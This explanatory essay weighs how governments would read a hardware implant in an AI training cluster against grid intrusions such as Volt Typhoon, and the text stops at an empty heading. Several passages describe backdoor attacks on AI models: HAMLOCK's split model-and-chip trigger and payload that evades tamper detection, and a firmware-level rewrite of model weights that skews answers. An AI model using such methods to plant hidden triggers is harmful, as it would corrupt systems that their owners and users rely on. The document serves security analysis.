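# Hardware Implants in AI Clusters and Malware in Power Grids: Why Their Discovery Is Read Differently

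## What is being compared, and what has actually been found?

A hardware implant is a component or circuit that someone has secretly added or altered so that a device also serves someone other than its owner. Malware in a power grid is hidden software that gives an intruder access to the computers a utility depends on. A state can use either to get into a rival's systems and stay there. When American officials find such access in power or water systems, they tend to conclude that the intruder is preparing for war. It is much less clear what a government would conclude from a hardware implant in the machines that train its most advanced AI models.

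The utility case is real. In November 2023 the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, discovered intruders in its network. According to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, they had been there since February, copying operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. Dragos (2025), the industrial security company that helped remove them, found them moving around near the systems that run physical equipment. Its attribution (the judgment of who is responsible for an operation, and how confidently) points to a group overlapping with Volt Typhoon, hackers whom Microsoft has linked to the Chinese government. The published accounts describe no disruption, and they describe an interest in the electrical side of the utility, although it also supplies water. Dragos nonetheless told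 SecurityWeek that the stolen data could help the intruders know where to strike later. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, reports Dragos's view that the breach was part of a wider Chinese effort at prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later.

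The AI case is hypothetical. If technicians opened a server in an AI data center and found a chip on its circuit board that appeared in none of the manufacturer's drawings, they would know that someone had gained access but not why. The intruder might have wanted to steal a copy of an unreleased model held on the server or, if the server was one of thousands training a new model, to sabotage a rival's training run.

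### Access, trigger and payload

Access is a way into a system and the ability to return to it. The payload is the part of an implant or malware that produces the effect, such as copying data or corrupting results. The trigger is the condition or signal that activates a dormant payload. An investigator can find one of these without the others. The published accounts of Littleton describe access and data copying, but no payload that could have cut the power.

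A laboratory attack called HAMLOCK has all three parts, and they are easy to tell apart. *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it. In the model, they changed the weights of at most three neurons so that those neurons gave unusually high values when a chosen pattern, such as a small colored square, appeared in a picture. In the chip, they placed two small circuits. The trigger circuit watches the neurons and reads a single bit, or the exponent, of their output. When signalled, the payload circuit adds a large bias to the output, which forces the model to pick the attacker's answer. An attacker would get access through the supply chain, since many such chips pass through outside design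 houses and foundries.

The simplest version of the attack made every model the team tried misclassify every marked image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by a few percent at most, and without the doctored chip the backdoor fired less than one percent of the time. Two standard tools for spotting tampered models found nothing, because the model behaves normally on its own. However, the experiment concerns custom chips that run finished models in phones, cars and similar devices, not in AI data centers, and the attacker has to doctor the model as well as the chip.

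### Boards, chips and firmware

HAMLOCK's circuits are inside a chip, so inspecting the board would not reveal them, whereas an implant on a circuit board is a separate part that could in principle be seen. The best-known alleged example is from 2018, when Bloomberg reported that a factory in China had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) explains how such a part might work. It would look like a signal coupler, one of hundreds of tiny components on the board, and would probably target the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and manage a server remotely. An attacker who controlled it would have the same remote control of the server.

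A firmware implant is hidden code in the low-level software stored on a device's chips, and it survives reinstalling the operating system. It adds no physical part, so a technician comparing the board with its drawings under a microscope would not find it. It can arrive by the same route as a hardware implant. *Compromise Hardware Supply Chain*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers both altered hardware and altered firmware when an adversary makes the change before the buyer receives the product. The adversary may make the change at the factory or through interdiction, which means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer to alter it or add a device.

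Hardware tampering can also involve software. The alleged Supermicro chip was a physical object whose likely purpose was to subvert the software on another chip, a controller that an attacker can also reach without physical contact. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium on an Nvidia computing platform. Working over the network, the researchers used a data processing unit, a chip that helps run the data center, to rewrite the model in the machine's memory in less than a minute. Afterwards the model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another test it told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack works only if certain protections are off, and Nvidia replied that strong memory protections block it. A government that announced "tampered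 AI hardware" could mean any of these attacks, which differ a good deal in who could have carried them out and when.

### What a training cluster does

An AI training cluster consists of thousands of linked AI chips used to train one model. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. The model weights are the numbers learned during that run, so anyone who copies them has the model.

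The chips have to stay in step because of the way the learning works. In the simplest arrangement each of N chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of data. At every step, chip *i* works out a gradient, *gᵢ*, a list of numbers giving the direction in which each weight should move. The chips then pool their results into an average,

*g* = (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g_N*) / *N*,

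and every copy of the model subtracts a small multiple of *g* from its weights. Only then can the next step begin, and a run repeats this a great many times. One chip that stops or slows down therefore holds up all the others.

A chip that returns a wrong answer does not delay the other chips. If one of *N* chips adds an error *e* to its gradient, the average shifts by *e*/*N*, and every copy of the model uses the shifted average. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the error shrinks ten-thousandfold, so a saboteur with a single implant would have to add enormous errors, which engineers might well notice, or corrupt the averaging itself. Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the model as well as the data. One chip's output then becomes the next chip's input, and an error can spread without being averaged down. The damage one implant could do therefore depends a lot on its position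 in this arrangement.

Accidental hardware faults produce symptoms similar to those of an implant. Some give a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A run that goes wrong for no visible reason is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a government would need the implant itself, or something close to it, to make that claim.

### Four purposes

Espionage is secretly taking information without damaging or altering the system it comes from. An implant doesn't quite fit this definition, since adding a part alters the machine, but most people would still call it spying if the machine keeps working correctly for its owner and the implant only sends out copies of information. Covert sabotage is degrading, altering or destroying a system while hiding who did it, or that anyone did it at all. Wartime disruption is disabling a rival's systems during a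 crisis or war, to hamper its forces or put pressure on its population. Officials have this use in mind when they call access to a power grid "prepositioning".

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability when no attack by that rival is imminent. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was not yet running but which Israel argued Iraq might one day use to build nuclear weapons. A pre-emptive attack is launched because the attacker believes it is about to be attacked. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack. Many lawyers and governments that accept some right to pre-emptive attack reject any right to preventive attack.

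An operation can be both covert sabotage, which is a method, and a preventive attack, which is defined by its purpose. Using a hidden circuit to spoil a rival's training runs for years, to keep the rival from building a stronger model, would be both. It would hardly count as pre-emption unless the rival were about to use the model in an attack.

### Exploitation and attack

The American military has its own vocabulary for this. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the doctrine manual known as JP 3-12, cyberspace exploitation covers intelligence work, the gathering of information and other steps that prepare for future military operations. It explicitly includes gaining and maintaining access to networks, and "positioning cyberspace capabilities to facilitate follow-on actions". Cyberspace attack covers actions that create "noticeable denial effects", which the manual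 lists as degradation, disruption and destruction, together with manipulation that leads to such effects in the physical world. (The Joint Staff has since revised the manual. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) rests on a copy of the new edition that its reporter saw; the 2018 edition was the last that anyone could read freely.)

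Under the manual's definitions, exploitation covers much more than espionage. An American unit that did to a Chinese utility what the intruders did at Littleton would be conducting exploitation, even if its orders were to make a blackout possible. The manual classifies actions by their effects and missions by the intent of whoever ordered them. A defender who finds an implant can study its effects but has to guess the intent behind it.

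An implant that copied model weights would also be exploitation, while one that halted a training run would be an attack. An implant that let the run finish on time but made the model slightly worse is harder to classify. The Joint Chiefs recognize manipulation in which the target "may appear to operate normally" until later effects reveal it, but they tie manipulation to physical effects, and a slightly worse model is not obviously a physical effect. It might count as degradation, but the manual measures degradation as a percentage of capacity, and nobody outside the operation would know the percentage. The doctrine also governs what American forces do and does not bind American officials when they describe what others have done to them.

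In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis of the sabotage malware fast16, the Chinese security firm Antiy says that people in China commonly call any activity that impairs or compromises network infrastructure a "cyberattack", whereas the American military uses the word only for actions that substantially disrupt a system. Antiy adds that access gained through exploitation can quickly become a means of attack. This is one firm's comment on ordinary speech, in a machine-translated text, and it does not show how Chinese officials classify operations in private. Still, if Beijing announced a "cyberattack" on one of its AI clusters, the word alone would not establish whether it meant theft or sabotage.

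### Confirmed, alleged and conjectured

By December 2026 no one had publicly confirmed finding a state-made hardware implant in an AI training cluster. One could have been found and kept secret. A company would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, and a government might prefer to watch the implant for a while.

The public record consists of allegations about other equipment. Bloomberg's Supermicro story relied on unnamed American officials. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, one of them described the targets as sensitive government networks and corporate secrets, which would make the aim espionage. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story, and Hackaday noted that nobody had independently verified that such servers were in use. In *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Markettos, a hardware-security researcher at Cambridge, judged that the story seemed to "pass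 the sniff test", but its plausibility does not show that the attack happened.

A few days later, a named source made a claim of his own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hacked Supermicro hardware is found in a U.S. telecom company's server* (2018), the security expert Yossi Appleboum said he had found an implant built into the network connector of a server at a large American telecommunications company. Odd communications from the machine had led to a physical inspection. Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but a confidentiality agreement kept the client's name out of the story, and Supermicro said that no customer had told it of any such component. This is probably the closest public claim to the altered board imagined above, though it concerned a telecom server. The telecom company's own technicians could not say what data was passing through it.

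Chinese authorities have raised the same fear about American chips. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and backdoors in the H20, a data-center chip made for the Chinese market. Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* reports that the regulator also pointed to talk among American experts of "remote shutdown" technology, and that Nvidia denied everything. That July the Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might carry backdoors planted during design or manufacture, which a vendor could use to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data and send it back. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's report on the warning, *陸國安部：境外晶片恐有「後門」 籲涉密單位用國產系統*, describes no actual case. The regulator was worried in part that someone could turn the chips off, while the ministry was mostly worried about leaked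 secrets.

Other activity around AI hardware is better documented. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, officials who spoke to Buckley and Barnes described a Chinese intelligence campaign to buy and smuggle advanced chips and to learn about their supply chains. Knowledge of a supply chain would help anyone who wanted to tamper with it, but any link between this campaign and tampering is conjecture.

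The claim that governments would read an implant in an AI cluster differently from malware in a power grid is therefore partly a prediction. Governments have reacted to malware found in power grids, but the prediction about AI clusters has to draw on those reactions, on earlier sabotage of other strategic programmes, and on disputed reports of tampered servers that were not used to train AI.

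## How did governments come to read hidden access to power grids as preparation for war?

Microsoft first described Volt Typhoon in May 2023, after finding the group inside organizations on Guam and the American mainland. As Bamber and Shelley recount in *Major Cyber Incident* (2026), the company concluded with medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The American government went further in February 2024, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI announced with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt several kinds of infrastructure. Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined the announcement. CISA's advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*,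 explains the reasoning in more detail than officials usually give.

### The February 2024 advisory

The agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organizations with weak security that provide essential services to larger organizations or important places. Several kinds of victim were on Guam, an American territory in the western Pacific with large naval and air bases that American forces would rely on in a war over Taiwan. The agencies saw signs that the intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

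The intruders usually got in through a router, firewall or similar device facing the internet, then went after the domain controller, the server that holds the passwords for a whole organization. They copied its password database, cracked the passwords elsewhere, and did very little after that. In one network they probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. The agencies took this as a sign that the intruders cared more about keeping their access than about using it right away, presumably because they wanted to be able to get in later.

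When the intruders did move around, they tended to move towards the machinery. Utilities try to keep their office network separate from their operational technology, the computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving through the office network and reached a server next to the operational side. There they looked through the saved connections in PuTTY, an ordinary program for logging in to other machines. Those connections could have let them into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Elsewhere they tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational equipment, and in one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

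They also copied files, including diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear. Someone who wanted to trip the right breaker would need a switchgear diagram, which would be of little use to a spy interested in American foreign policy. The agencies concluded that the choice of targets and the pattern of behavior did not fit traditional espionage.

Some of this evidence also fits spying, since a patient spy would renew passwords, keep quiet and value five years of access. The movement towards control systems is much harder to explain as spying, and the agencies' case probably depends on it most. But they gave details for only a handful of victims, so an outsider can't tell how often this movement occurred.

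The technical evidence also could not show when the intruders meant to act. The link to war came from what American intelligence already believed about Chinese strategy. CISA's *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat* quotes the intelligence community's 2024 assessment that Beijing, if it thought a major conflict was near, would consider attacking American infrastructure to hinder decisions in Washington, cause panic and slow the movement of troops. According to The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning for 'destructive cyberattacks'*, newspapers had reported the previous summer that officials connected the campaign with a possible invasion of Taiwan. In the Transportation Security Administration's press release accompanying the advisory, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that what her teams had found was "likely the tip of the iceberg", and officials described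 a shift in Chinese activity from espionage to prepositioning.

Canada signed the same advisory, but its cyber agency judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure. It worried mainly that a blackout in the United States would spread to Canada. That makes sense if the danger comes from a war in which the United States is the main opponent, so the judgment depended on who would be fighting whom as well as on what the investigators found.

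### Access without a weapon

"Grid malware" is a loose term here because, according to the agencies, Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once it was inside a victim's network. Its operators typed commands by hand and used the administration tools already on the machines, a practice known as living off the land. Exceptions included a program that opened a hidden channel out of one victim's network, and malware that the group put on hijacked home and office routers to disguise where its traffic came from. But the agencies described no code that would open a breaker or poison a water supply, and no trigger for such code. They had found access, and they inferred the intent behind it.

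Ukraine is the best evidence that this inference is reasonable. On December 23, 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had been in the companies' networks for months. Malware called BlackEnergy had helped them get in, but they opened the breakers themselves, using stolen passwords and the operators' control software. They then wiped computers and overwrote the firmware in devices that connected substations to the control rooms, so crews had to go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

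In December 2016 the same group cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with a purpose-built program, Industroyer. It sent commands in the protocols that substation equipment uses, and its timer was set for that evening. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Industroyer had a trigger and a payload, but the 2015 attack needed only access and someone at a keyboard, so a defender who found the intruders a week before that blackout would have found something quite like what CISA found in 2024.

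The group returned to the simpler method in October 2022. According to the security company Mandiant, it used control software already installed at a Ukrainian substation to trip breakers while Russian missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country. That is very close to the scenario American officials have in mind for Taiwan, but Russia's actions in Ukraine are weak evidence of what China intends. The 2015 and 2016 blackouts were also short, and it's not obvious that one hour or even six without power would do much to stop an army.

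The United States appears to seek hidden access to foreign power grids as well. In June 2019 the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that American operators had placed computer code inside Russia's grid, partly to warn Moscow and partly to be ready to strike if a major conflict broke out. President Trump called the story untrue and also called its publication "a virtual act of treason", two claims that are hard to reconcile. American officials had accused Russia in 2018 of getting into the control systems of American energy companies. When they read such access as preparation for war, they may be drawing partly on what they know about their own side's use of it. That experience could mislead them, because a state may break into a rival's networks to learn about threats to itself, and Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that the rival can easily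 mistake this for preparation to attack.

### A target with little worth stealing

The agencies' judgment rests on a rule of thumb that the less there is to steal in a network, the more likely a hidden intruder wants to disrupt it. A small water utility has billing records, maps and pump manuals. If a foreign intelligence service spends nine months in its network, theft looks like a poor explanation. An AI training cluster holds model weights that a rival would very much want, so on this rule alone an intruder there would look like a thief.

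American officials have treated break-ins by Salt Typhoon, another group they link to China, as espionage. In 2024 the group was found to have broken into several large American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA said that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and information about court-ordered surveillance requests. They called it a cyber espionage campaign, and the title of an international advisory in August 2025 referred to a "global espionage system". According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the United States sees Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, whereas Salt Typhoon resembles the spying that the United States does itself.

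Officials read Salt Typhoon's break-ins at phone companies as an attempt to get the many secrets those companies carry, which fits the rule. But the agencies also found Volt Typhoon in the communications sector, and Microsoft's original warning in 2023 was specifically about communications. An intruder could have reason to spy on a phone company in peacetime and to disable it in a war. The two cases differed mostly in what the intruders did. Salt Typhoon went for calls and wiretap records, while Volt Typhoon went for passwords and a way to reach the machinery.

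The rule is also less reliable when there is something to steal. Theft is then a good explanation, but the intruder could still want to disrupt the network later, and control of a phone company's routers would probably allow it. Officials seem to stop looking for signs of planned sabotage once espionage is enough to explain what they see. This habit may well lead them to the right answer most of the time, but an intruder could exploit it to hide an intention to sabotage.

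### Volt Typhoon in 2026

In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecom company Lumen, published findings that fit the rule less well. It had been tracking a relay network it calls Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon began building before the FBI took down its older network of hijacked routers in December 2023. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) describes how the group built each chain of hijacked devices for a single session and then dismantled it. The group used these chains to attack the systems that companies use to manage their entire networks. An intruder who breaks into one of those systems gets in one step most of what Volt Typhoon used to collect slowly.

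Silent Train's targets differed from those the 2024 advisory emphasized. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, describes a three-year operation against government, defense and critical infrastructure networks. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), summarizing his reporting, says that most of the targets were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties. Such organizations hold a lot of information worth stealing, and Help Net Security lists data theft among the network's uses. It also describes a separate report by Cisco's researchers on a group that used custom malware to take encryption keys from network controllers. That group's infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, but the overlap doesn't prove that the same group is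 behind both.

By the rule of thumb, this looks more like espionage. Lumen nonetheless thinks the group was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific, because the targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen may be right, since American forces in the Pacific are headquartered in Hawaii and disrupting a military contractor's network could slow a deployment. But a spy interested in the Pacific would choose Hawaii too. Volt Typhoon's reputation now seems to influence how analysts interpret its activity, and they would probably have called the same activity espionage if they had never heard of the group. The officials cited in McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (2026) come close to conceding the ambiguity. They say the targets are great for gathering intelligence and could also allow an adversary to shut off power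 or cut access to ports.

DiMolfetta adds, citing anonymous sources, that Energy Department and utility facilities have also had trouble with the group. The Energy Department designs nuclear weapons and also sells electricity from federal dams, so even a confirmed break-in there would not reveal its purpose without more detail.

### Denials, and a meeting in Geneva

China has consistently denied being behind Volt Typhoon. According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, American officials were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group. In 2024, a Chinese state cybersecurity center published several reports that tied the activity to a ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing the threat to win funding from Congress.

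In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had departed from their public position at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where they linked the intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to American support for Taiwan. The meeting was with members of the outgoing Biden administration. Many headlines called the remarks an admission, which overstates the reporting. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the key passage, in which a former American official describes the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" and says that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Journal's sources declined to be named, and all the interpretation comes from the American side. Beijing publicly rejected the story.

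If the account is accurate, it is stronger evidence that China was responsible than that China was planning an attack. SecurityWeek reports that the American officials came away thinking the intrusions were meant to scare the United States out of getting involved in a conflict over Taiwan. A threat only works if the other side knows about it, and Volt Typhoon worked hard to keep its access hidden. Perhaps Beijing wanted a secret option to attack and, once the Americans had found it, hinted at its purpose to get some use out of the discovery. China would still be preparing to be able to attack, but it would be using that ability as a deterrent. A government that sees the access this way might respond differently from one that expects a surprise attack.

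### How good is the evidence?

The agencies based their 2024 judgment on break-ins they had helped clean up at critical infrastructure organizations. These break-ins may not have been typical of the campaign. If Volt Typhoon was also inside defense contractors and universities at the time, and others were handling those cases or nobody had noticed them, then the cases CISA saw would look more like preparation for sabotage than the campaign as a whole. The Silent Train findings make this a little more plausible, although the group may simply have changed its targets. Lumen's observations are also incomplete, as its lead researcher has warned.

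The argument from low-value targets also depends on outsiders knowing what the intruder values. The agencies noted that some small victims serve larger organizations, so an intruder could use a small utility to reach a customer with secrets, such as a military base. That aim would explain the choice of some targets without any plan for a blackout, but it would not so easily explain an interest in relays and switchgear or the attempts to log in to operational equipment.

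A more basic objection is that preparing for something is different from intending to do it. Armed forces plan for wars that their governments hope never to fight, and gaining access to a network takes too long to leave until a crisis. In the American doctrine manual discussed above, such positioning is a routine part of exploitation. On this view, Volt Typhoon shows that China wants the option of disrupting American infrastructure, but gives little evidence of whether it expects to use that option.

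This objection seems right, but it weakens the official position less than it might appear to. The agencies mostly claimed that the hackers were positioning themselves to have the option of attacking in a crisis or conflict. Claims about what China would do in a war, or when it might start one, need other evidence. The doubts about selection and stepping stones are more serious because they concern whether disruption was the main purpose. Even so, the hackers' movement towards control systems at several victims is difficult to account for any other way, and prepositioning remains the best explanation for the utility cases. It is a much less secure explanation for the government and defense targets of 2026. In September of that year, Bamber and Shelley called the activity a "long-running espionage campaign" that others assessed to be prepositioning, which allows for both purposes.

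### Radios in solar inverters

Volt Typhoon got in through software and stolen passwords, but officials have also had to interpret the discovery of unexpected physical components. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid. One source said that devices including cellular radios had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

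Manufacturers build inverters to allow remote updates and maintenance, and utilities usually put a firewall in front of them so that they can't communicate directly with China. A hidden radio would bypass the firewall. Someone who used it to switch off many inverters at once, or to change their settings, might destabilize the grid. In the Reuters story, experts estimated that control of three to four gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. A manufacturers' association put the European capacity linked to Chinese-made inverters at more than 200 gigawatts. One of the two anonymous sources called the devices a built-in way to physically destroy the grid.

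This interpretation of hidden hardware as preparation for war came quickly, but it came from two unnamed people who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The Energy Department was more careful and told Reuters that the function "may not have malicious intent". In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for credible named sources. Other officials still took the reports seriously. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) describes a Federal Highway Administration warning that operators should scan roadside chargers, weather stations and traffic cameras for hidden radios.

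The Energy Department then had its national laboratories inspect inverters. In a report dated January 20, 2026, which it shared with the industry but did not publish, the department found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. Groom, who saw the report for Reuters, writes that the laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their documentation, in ways they judged harmless and unintentional. Such mismatches likely occur because the documents often list only the communication features that the manufacturer has switched on (pv magazine, *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*, 2026). The sample was small, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it included the devices that had worried Reuters' sources. The department also warned that supply-chain threats persist. It thought that one tampered inverter was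 unlikely to affect the whole grid, and that a coordinated attack across many sites could do more but would be harder to carry out.

In July 2026, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added all foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, on the instructions of a group of executive agencies. The rule applies even to inverters from allied countries, though a department can grant exemptions. The agencies warned of both disruption and spying, saying that foreign firms might turn the inverters off, use them to collect data, or help a foreign government with surveillance. An FCC fact sheet says the ban applies only to new models, so people can keep using the inverters they have and shops can keep selling models already approved. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that the installed inverters contain weapons. PV Tech's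 *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* notes that the ban came months after the Energy Department had found nothing malicious.

On August 26 President Trump declared a national emergency over the electricity grid. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), starts from the claim that foreign actors are increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities in the system. According to *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026), it warns that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" and lets the energy secretary block purchases or set conditions on equipment already installed. The secretary must first find that the supplier is a security risk and that there is a danger such as sabotage, catastrophic effects on infrastructure or harm to national security, but does not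 have to find an actual backdoor. DW reports that concern is growing in Europe too, although there is still no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a grid there.

### Modems in port cranes

The case of the port cranes was similar. ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, made most of the large cranes that unload container ships in the United States. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American defense officials were worried sensors on the cranes might track military cargo, and that a 2021 intelligence assessment had considered whether Beijing could also slow port traffic. In 2024 two congressional committees reported that some cranes contained cellular modems that the ports had not ordered, and the Coast Guard imposed security requirements on operators of Chinese-made cranes. ZPMC denied that its cranes were a risk, and the American port authorities'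 association said it knew of no security breach involving them.

As with the inverters, officials feared both spying and disruption and never really settled on one. A crane's records of what the army is shipping would be useful to a spy in any year, while stopping the crane would be useful to an enemy in the first weeks of a war. The modem would allow either, and would also be useful to maintenance staff.

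Officials do not seem to read unexplained hardware the way they read Volt Typhoon. At the water utility, they could follow an intruder from machine to machine over nine months and judge his purpose from where he went. When investigators find a radio inside an inverter, they can learn what it is capable of, but unless they catch someone using it, they have no behavior to interpret, and the manufacturer usually has an innocent explanation that is hard to disprove. The American government accused China of prepositioning over Volt Typhoon, but over inverters and cranes it mostly restricted purchases and told operators to tighten their security. It could justify those measures without settling what the devices were for.

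## How long does an implant last, and when would it be found?

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years, but it had to keep working to maintain that access because passwords change and companies replace servers. A hardware implant doesn't need this upkeep, but its owner has less freedom to change plans, which could matter to an investigator trying to work out the implant's purpose.

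### Removing an intruder

A utility can usually get rid of an intruder who relies on stolen passwords and ordinary software. It resets every account, including those that machines use to log in to each other, rebuilds the affected computers from clean copies, and patches or replaces the router he came in through. This is slow, and if staff miss one account, he may be back a month later. But a utility that does it properly can keep most of its equipment.

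Rebuilding a server does not touch its firmware. In January 2026 Binarly, a firmware security company, announced two new vulnerabilities in the baseboard management controllers of Supermicro servers. It said attackers could use them to install malicious firmware that survives the wipe a server usually gets before its next use. In a rented data center, the next customer may be an AI company with a model to protect. Binarly called the implants "difficult-to-remove", but it had a commercial interest in that description because it sells protection against such attacks and was promoting a conference talk. An owner can in principle write a clean copy over the bad firmware or, if that fails, replace the chip that stores it.

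The owner has to find an implant before removing it. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a product that compares a machine's firmware with a database of 15 million known good images. This should catch changes made after the manufacturer released the firmware, but it would help much less if someone had altered the firmware inside the manufacturer, because the altered version would be the official one. Reading the code instead is hardly practical. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) puts the software on a management controller at about 8.9 million lines of C, compared with 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel. Attackers already use these controllers. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 CISA added a flaw in one widely used controller to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, apparently the first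 such flaw on the list.

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that rewrites a model's weights in memory. An attacker could start from a management controller or a data processing unit. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist who reviewed the work for CNN, said it was basically the same as other attacks through direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes a computer's memory without going through the main processor, and that he saw no reason to doubt the results (story carried by Scripps News). Loading the model again from a clean copy would presumably remove the altered weights, but the attacker could keep control of the management controller or data processing unit. The researchers tampered with a model that was answering questions, not with a training run. In a training run, altered weights would probably also be saved in checkpoints, the copies of the run's state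 that engineers make at intervals.

No reset or rebuild will remove a change to the chip itself. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that nobody can patch such a change after manufacture, and that it may keep working for as long as the device does. The owner has to replace the part. Even that may not help if the change was in the masks, the templates a factory uses to print every chip of a given design, because a spare from the same production run would have the same flaw.

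### Limits on a permanent implant

AI chips do not stay important for long. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and the most demanding training runs move to newer chips sooner than that. Utilities can keep a transformer or a protective relay for decades. An implant in an AI chip could therefore last for the chip's whole life and still matter for less time than a patient intruder at a water company. Older AI chips often move to lighter work, such as running finished models, where a circuit designed to disturb training might have no effect.

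The implant's owner may also be unable to reach it. Volt Typhoon's operators typed their commands from outside, which they couldn't do on a network with no outside connection, so an implant there would have to trigger itself. Help Net Security describes a version of HAMLOCK's trigger that fires after the chip has processed a set number of inputs. Isolation therefore does more to prevent theft than sabotage, because a spy has to get the model weights out of the building, while a corrupted calculation does its damage inside.

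The designers of a hardware implant have to decide what it does before the chip is made, perhaps two years before anyone uses that chip to train a model, whereas an intruder with software access can change plans later. In the meantime, AI engineers may change the model's structure or the format in which the chips store numbers. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent hardware faults in 7,664 training runs using three such formats, and found that the damage depended heavily on the format and on which part of the chip was faulty. The study was about accidental faults, but a saboteur would have the same problem, because a circuit built around one format might do very little in the next one.

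An implant's fixed function sometimes makes the intruder's purpose easier to read. HAMLOCK's payload forces the model to give a chosen wrong answer when the trigger appears, and an investigator who worked that out would not think it was for spying. But Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that makes a small processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. Its function is fixed too, yet it reveals almost as little about purpose as a stolen administrator's password would, because the attacker could use the privileges to copy secrets or to corrupt results.

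How strongly a circuit indicates intent depends on how narrow its function is. An intruder who wants to keep several options open would presumably choose a broad function. A narrow one is better evidence, but only of what the designers wanted when they designed it. Volt Typhoon repeatedly copied passwords, which showed that someone still wanted the access. A circuit gives no such sign of continuing interest, because the government that ordered it may have dropped the plan years ago and have no way of taking the circuit back.

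### Inspecting the silicon

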